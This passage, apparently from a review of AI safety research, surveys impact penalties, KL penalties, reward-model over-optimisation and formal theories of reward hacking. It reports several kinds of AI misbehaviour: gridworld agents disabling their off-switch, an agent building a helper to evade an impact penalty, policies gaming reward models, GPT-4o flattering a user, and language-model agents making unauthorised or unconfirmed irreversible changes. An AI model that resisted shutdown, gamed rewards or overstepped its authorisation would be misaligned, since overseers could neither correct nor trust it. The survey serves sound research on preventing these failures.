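Turner's group expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used stepwise inaction and penalised gains in reachability. The table therefore does not show that goals are a better basis for a penalty than states.

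The AUP agent without a model failed because of a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately changes the attainable return by only 1. An agent needs a model of the world to compare disabling the switch with being switched off, which gives a change of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount rate of 0.996 used in the tests.

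Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test. The agent disabled the switch under undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, although this penalty had passed their other three tests when it counted only losses of reachability. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch intact in Krakovna's version of the test but failed Turner's. This may be because Krakovna's group tuned the penalty weight for each test, while Turner's group kept it at 0.67.

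In Turner's gridworlds, an agent with a penalty weight $w$ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal. The penalty before weighting was therefore exactly 1, and finishing the task was worth $1 - w$. With a very small weight, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. Turner's group suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which Armstrong and Levinstein had thought unsafe. These gridworlds had a range of weights at which the agent acted without doing damage, but other worlds may not.

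### SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible accident each. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell in a grid lives or dies on the next step depending on how many live neighbours it has. SafeLife has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like this.

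In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward by creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Each level contained fragile patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score compared the green cells' final positions with where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score was zero, and each disturbed pattern added about 4.

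The researchers could not calculate reachability between billions of states, so they used AUP with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program recorded what it saw. The researchers then trained a network to compress each view into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase this reward. It then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps, with the penalty's weight rising from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers did not give the agent any information at any stage that green cells mattered.

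The results below compare this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

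The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty should lower them. The agents had not learned perfect policies, and Turner's group suggests that the penalty may have happened to guide their learning.

A cruder penalty, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, reduced side effects more than AUP did in the second and fourth tasks. The agent caused most of the change in those worlds, so the crude penalty nearly measured the green-cell score itself. But its agents earned less reward, partly because they could not move a crate even temporarily without being penalised. When other cells appeared at random, the agents wandered about and usually earned no reward.

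Turner and colleagues also varied the settings on the first task. At the standard final weight of 0.1, the penalised agent earned 98 per cent of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half the side effects. This reduction was much smaller than the 72 per cent cut in the main comparison, perhaps because the method was sensitive to which random levels it trained on. At a weight of 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

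One auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight worked worse, whereas in the earlier gridworlds more goals had reduced side effects. The researchers could not explain this unexpected result.

In the main comparison, agents were tested on the levels where they had trained. With more training levels, side effects tended to rise, but AUP still beat the unpenalised agent, even when every episode took place on a new level. The penalty affects only what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

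### When doing nothing is a poor baseline

All of these results depend on inaction being safe. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if the baseline is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

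One reply is to replace inaction with a simple policy that people know to be safe, such as following the road. That would handle the coffee case, but experts would have to design a safe policy for each kind of task, which a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

Chaotic environments cause a different problem. An agent's slightest movement may eventually change the weather, so if its model were good enough to predict this, every action would count as a large impact. A high penalty weight would then keep the agent from doing anything, while a weight low enough to let it work might not prevent real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world coarsely. Lindner and colleagues reply that chaotic effects can show up even in a coarse description, and that an advanced agent may replace its description with a more detailed one, in which case better predictions would make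 the problem worse.

Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. Rollouts do not solve this. If wind through the open door is going to knock over a vase, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not undo that penalty.

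The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna proposes using that baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns it only while the task remains done. The agent would then lose its reward if it broke the rescued vase, but not if it closed the door. If rewards are rare, the designers could instead restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns one.

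Krakovna developed a *future tasks* variant of the idea the same year. The agent receives extra reward according to how well it could carry out possible later tasks from the state it leaves the world in. Lindner and colleagues describe this as rewarding similarity to a baseline instead of penalising departures from it.

They object to the proposed change in the task reward for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore side effects that come after the task is done. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. Finally, an agent that goes on earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting was still unsolved in 2021. The objection about being switched off seems especially serious, since much of the case for AUP depends on its off-switch result.

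### Helpers and the choice of goals

AUP measures what the agent itself can attain, which leaves a loophole. Armstrong argued that an agent could build a helper to pursue the task without restraint. The helper could also restrict the agent so that it could attain exactly as much as if it had done nothing. Every $V_i$ would then match the baseline and the penalty would be zero, however much the helper changed the world.

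Building the helper takes several actions, and the agent is penalised for any that change its own prospects before the helper is ready. The total penalty might be large, but a capable agent might find a way to keep it small. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner argued that a workable design only has to stop the AI from gaining much power for itself, without tracking the power of others. Koen Holtman thought that any account of dangerous power-seeking must include at least two agents. The helper argument supports Holtman, since the power ends up with an agent that the penalty does not measure. The gridworld tests cannot settle the disagreement because their agents had no way to build a helper.

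Someone must also choose the auxiliary goals, or decide which future tasks count. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty cannot work well without some notion of value, because an impact can be good, bad or neutral. For example, people mind if an agent causes a hurricane, but not if it alters the weather slightly.

The SafeLife result is the best reply, since a single goal protected the green patterns even though nobody had designed the goal or mentioned the patterns. But destroying a pattern in SafeLife closes off many possible futures, and some harms people care about do not. Armstrong objected that killing a pedestrian is bad while startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Vika answered that hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options, so the penalty would be larger. This seems right for the pedestrian, but it gives no obvious way to weigh ten pigeons against two cats, which is the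 kind of choice Holtman raised.

Turner conceded that avoiding ordinary side effects completely would require detailed human values, but saw the main purpose of an impact penalty as preventing catastrophic power-seeking, which should not require them. Turner added that AUP would not penalise an agent for breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, because the vase would never affect what the agent could attain. Krakovna suggested that an agent could learn some of the missing values from human feedback, or by observing how people have arranged the world, and use them to weight different states. How well the penalty worked would then depend on what the agent had learned about people.

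### Language-model agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large-scale test of relative reachability or AUP on language-model agents, which act by calling tools, for instance to send an email or edit a file. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) attributes the limited use of impact penalties to their need for observable states. Unlike a gridworld agent, which can list every square, an agent working on the internet sees only a tiny part of what it might affect.

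The closest published relative of AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three weaknesses of the original: it requires the best attainable return on every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose the weight, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. In their version, smaller language models called overseers give each possible action a score. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

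$$U(s, a) - w_t \sum_i \big| q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0) \big|,$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating of the action, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action.

The weight changes after every step. If $\ell_t$ is the observed harm and $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designers will tolerate, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady at one violation in ten steps. Given a harmless baseline action that the overseers can tell apart from the others, the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed $\alpha$.

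Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games that score both progress and ethical violations. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options on themes such as honesty and harm. Without the penalty, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent and the reward to 49.0, though the drop in reward was within the variation between runs. A stricter target of 5 per cent gave a rate of 6.2 per cent and a reward of 39.5. The method also kept harm close to its targets in a coding test, but the agent solved fewer problems.

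This method handles the choice of weight well, but it uses information that the original penalties were designed to do without. It needs a report of harm after each step, which a language model provided in the games. The same reports determined the baseline action, which was the option with the fewest violations. The designers also chose what each overseer looked for. The penalty applies only when the agent chooses an action, so it does not train the model to behave differently. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

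Other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of the changes the user had authorised, which took the place of an inaction baseline. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Typically, a model replied to the wrong email or added an unrequested comment to a linked ticket. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, although they had been instructed to ask.

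*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies agents for which just reading something can prevent a later change, a side effect that most tests of tool use ignore. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether a model will give up resources to avoid killing animals, which is closer to the trade-off that a penalty weight imposes.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained models to avoid side effects without using an impact penalty. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labelled according to whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The labels, assigned by hand, partly replace a reachability calculation. A program uses them to check that the agent asked before every irreversible action, did not repeat actions such as sending or paying,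 and read the current data before changing it.

The researchers trained small models on examples of correct behaviour. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B's success rate on familiar kinds of office task from 53 to 99 per cent. Across 498 of these tasks, the number of irreversible actions it took without confirmation fell from 94 to zero.

The caution did not carry over well to new tools. In an online shop new to the model, training on the cleaned-up data raised success from 74 to 83 per cent, but unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The model had apparently learned to be careful with particular tools instead of with irreversible actions in general. Kovalenko and Redchych tried adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions and renaming some of the tools in training. The number of unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, too small a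 change to rule out chance.

Further training that contrasted good actions with bad ones was more like a penalty. It cut unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, compared with 24 for a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. But success fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

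## The KL penalty and the measured curve of over-optimisation, from 2019

Impact penalties have mostly been used in simulated worlds, but in 2019 OpenAI began using the KL penalty to train language models on human judgements. By 2022 OpenAI's researchers had also measured the whole curve of over-optimisation.

### Training from human feedback

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so they used human feedback to train the model in three steps.

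The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a paid labeller picks the best. The researchers had found that people struggled to score responses consistently on an absolute scale.

The second step is to fit a reward model to those choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and for a pair of responses it predicts that a person will prefer $y_1$ with probability

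$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means an 88 per cent chance. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

The third step is to train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The KL penalty enters here. For each response, the policy receives

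$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - w \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is $w$ times the KL divergence.

The penalty kept the policy writing the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were meaningful, and it stopped the policy from giving the same response every time. In the style tasks, where labellers judged only the style, it also kept the text readable.

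The policy that maximises $R$ exactly is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/w}$. An extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $w = 1$, and about 485 million times as likely when $w = 0.05$, a value OpenAI used the following year. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, so their final divergence depends on more than the weight. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same weight could finish at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and had the program adjust the weight by up to 2 per cent at a time to reach it.

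### Summaries that got worse

The 2019 summarisation experiments showed that labellers' judgements could also be a flawed proxy for summary quality. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and labellers could quickly check that a copied sentence was accurate.

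In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labellers more closely and used larger models. With a moderate penalty, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

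The researchers then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model. They trained several policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different penalty weight, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

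The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but in a strange dialect. Most ended with some version of "pls halp", and one, about a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

The begging may have come from a quirk in the reward model. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts that did not ask for advice, a later reward model of the same size preferred the altered version about two-thirds of the time. A larger model preferred it only a quarter of the time.

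The divergence was also sensitive to the penalty weight. In three runs against the same reward model, weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the weight multiplied the divergence by five.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the curve precisely with human judges would have been very expensive, because the differences are small and each point needs many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold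 score at any point, at almost no cost.

They optimised with reinforcement learning, switching off the KL penalty in all but one set of experiments, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling does not train the policy. It generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In one example of best-of-$n$ going wrong, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

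The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ has a simple formula. Rank every response the policy might give by its proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of responses that score lower. For an ordinary response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

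For $n = 64$ this gives $4.16 - 0.98 \approx 3.2$ nats. If responses can tie, the formula is an upper bound. The divergence grows slowly with $n$. It is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion samples.

Best-of-$n$ cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before, so it also has a quantiliser's guarantee, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

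### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. They set the initial policy's average score to zero. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. In both formulas $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly it turns into a loss.

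Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $a - 2bd$, which is zero at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, it is $a - b \ln d - b$, which is zero when $\ln d = a/b - 1$. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
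| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

(A chart caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-$n$ score, but that is where the maximum lies, not its height.)

For best-of-$n$ with the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. It returns to zero at $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million. With a few hundred samples, best-of-$n$ might lose some quality to over-optimisation but would be unlikely to end up worse than at the start, because the number of samples limits the divergence, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

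The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right for very small changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

Of the two methods, reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a figure of 10 nats is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

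### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell steadily. The value of $d$ at the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, so even a modest fall in $b$ moves the peak much further out. If $a/b$ rises from 3 to 4, the peak occurs at 2.7 times the original $d$, or 7.4 times the original KL divergence.

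Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

The larger of the two policy sizes tested did not over-optimise sooner, which surprised the researchers. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

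Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied one in 2026. It models the task as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a divergence of at most $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant to any one prompt, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

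$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

So the divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm growth explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Those experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of the policy's outputs, so it is less certain that the same limit suits reinforcement learning.

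### Why the score falls, and what the penalty did

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Then half of any gain in the proxy is real and half is luck. The true score lags behind but never turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar responses, as Wang and colleagues do. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. (Later theorists showed that noise alone can defeat a KL penalty if very large errors are common enough.)

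If this explanation is right, a KL penalty should help, because it keeps the policy near familiar responses. The researchers tested several penalty weights with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty weight. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but an unpenalised run had the same gold score when it passed that point. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, which made the proxy look more trustworthy than it was.

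The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already limits how much the policy changes at each update, which may have had some of the same effect as the penalty. Lambert, however, writes that a heavier penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence. If the 2022 result holds generally, a KL penalty is a convenient way to stop at a chosen point, but it does not help find the peak.

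A gold model also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The copied summaries of 2019 are one example of this gap. Lambert gives another from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so agreeable that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

One early fix was to collect new comparisons as the policy changed and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final score would rise by $b\,d \ln k$. At the distance where the score peaks with a single reward model, four stages would multiply the gain by about 2.4. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage, but did not test this.

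Another repair was to train several reward models and distrust any response on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

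$$\bar r(x, y) - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_i\!\left[r_i(x, y)\right].$$

Suppose four reward models give a response 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The average is 3, so it beats a response that all five score at 2.5. Its lowest score is 2, and because the variance of its scores is 4, its penalised average with $\lambda = 0.5$ is $3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. Both cautious methods therefore choose the other response, which scores 2.5 under each.

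The experiments followed the 2022 design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human labellers disagree about that often. For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious method over-optimised, but the plain average over-optimised when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

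Those are strong results, but the five reward models all started from the same pretrained language model and could easily share its mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models and made five reward models from each. Ensembles drawn from different pretrained models did better than ensembles drawn from one. In best-of-$n$ summarisation with the largest of these reward models, a larger evaluating model rated the output better than the original policy's 90 per cent of the time for an ensemble drawn from different pretrained models, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble drawn from one, and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model.

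Even in the varied ensembles, the members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, although lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

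A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the evaluator trained on it. The synthetic experiments may therefore be too optimistic, since their proxies learned from the gold model's own labels. *Helping or Herding?* has better evidence about real training, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports its conclusion. It proves that an ensemble cancels independent errors, but that if its members share a bias, the policy converges on outputs that the biased average scores highly.

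### Training without a separate reward model

If the reward model is the weak point, it is natural to try removing it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = w \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

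The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The designers can therefore substitute this expression into the formula for human choices and train the policy directly to predict those choices, without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. The policy serves as its own reward model, and $w$ still controls how far it moves from the reference.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this did not remove the problem. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty weights each. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the divergence grew, quality rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties,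 most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest over-optimised less, especially with IPO.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, so the data do not show which is right. Correcting for summary length did not solve the problem either. A model's accuracy in predicting human preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for the peak.

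### The penalty in 2026

By 2026 research on over-optimisation had converged on keeping the trained policy within a set divergence of its reference, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Practice is more divided, since several of the recipes Lambert lists for tool-using agents omit the penalty. This is probably because such agents often earn their reward from automatic checks, such as unit tests. Unlike a reward model, a unit test does not become less accurate as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, though an agent may still find ways to pass the test without doing the work. Leading companies do not publish all their recipes, so outsiders cannot say how common the penalty is in their training. Researchers who omit the penalty still commonly monitor the divergence because, as Lambert notes, a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

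## Theories of when a proxy fails, from 2020

Gao and colleagues fitted curves that describe over-optimisation in one set of experiments, but these curves cannot be used to tell which other proxies will fail. From 2020, several groups looked for mathematical conditions under which a proxy fails. Each group assumed a different flaw in the proxy, and the flaw determines which remedies can work.

### Leaving something out

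*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. The designer wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so an agent eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure.

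Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, but the total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

The damage stops at zero in this example, but in others it can continue without limit. With two attributes, revenue $a$ and well-being $w$, and the constraint $e^a + e^w \le 2$, the total is highest at $a = w = 0$. An agent that maximises revenue alone can raise $a$ to 0.690 by letting $w$ fall to about −5, and to 0.693 by letting it fall to about −8. Revenue can never exceed 0.6931 (the natural logarithm of 2), but the agent can always get a little closer to that limit by lowering well-being further.

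Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that every proxy that omits an attribute leads to unlimited loss if two conditions hold, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. First, any change to the world, if continued far enough, must become impossible or make the world bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or takes more to produce than the last. It would fail if, for example, revenue and well-being could always be exchanged one for one, because the agent could then raise revenue forever without lowering their total.

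One remedy is to make the agent hold fixed every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Impact penalties are based on this idea. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the agent might destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain, because the only safe choice is then to switch the agent off at once. If the agent never wastes resources, the designer can put the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy, let the agent make a small improvement, and then choose the attributes again. For this to work, the designer has to know which attributes matter most at each point, and the agent must not change the world faster than the designer can react.

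Including every attribute in the proxy does not solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses Neth's objection that the earlier model ignores proxies that include every attribute but in simplified form. In one example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may do best by its own measure when it sacrifices satisfaction completely.

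A proxy that rises with every attribute leads the agent to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But Cross and colleagues proved that for any such state, however poor, some proxy of this kind is highest there. They did not estimate how likely training is to produce a proxy that leads to a poor state.

### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need for any improvement in it to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

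$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

If no such pair exists among the policies being considered, the rewards are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy can be less detailed than the true reward.

For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is never worth more than cleaning a room that the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

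The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Most learning agents choose at random to some extent, and this changes the result. Consider three policies with these values:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the proxy is unhackable, because it gives B and C the same reward but never ranks two policies in the wrong order. If the agent can also follow A with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.7, this mixture has true and proxy rewards of 3 each. Switching to it from B raises the proxy reward from 0 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 3, so the proxy is now hackable.

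The only way to prevent this is to give B a proxy reward of 6, which makes the proxy rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. B's true reward is six-tenths of the way from C's to A's. If its proxy reward is at any other fraction, some mixture of A and C falls between the two fractions, and the proxy and the true reward rank B and that mixture in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies in a finite environment, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when considering only policies that score nearly the best possible proxy reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because either set still contains small variations in every direction, which is enough for the proof.

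Stricter restrictions do help. In the three-policy example, the proxy is unhackable if the agent may mix B with C but may not mix either with A. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Finding one may require knowing a lot about the true reward.

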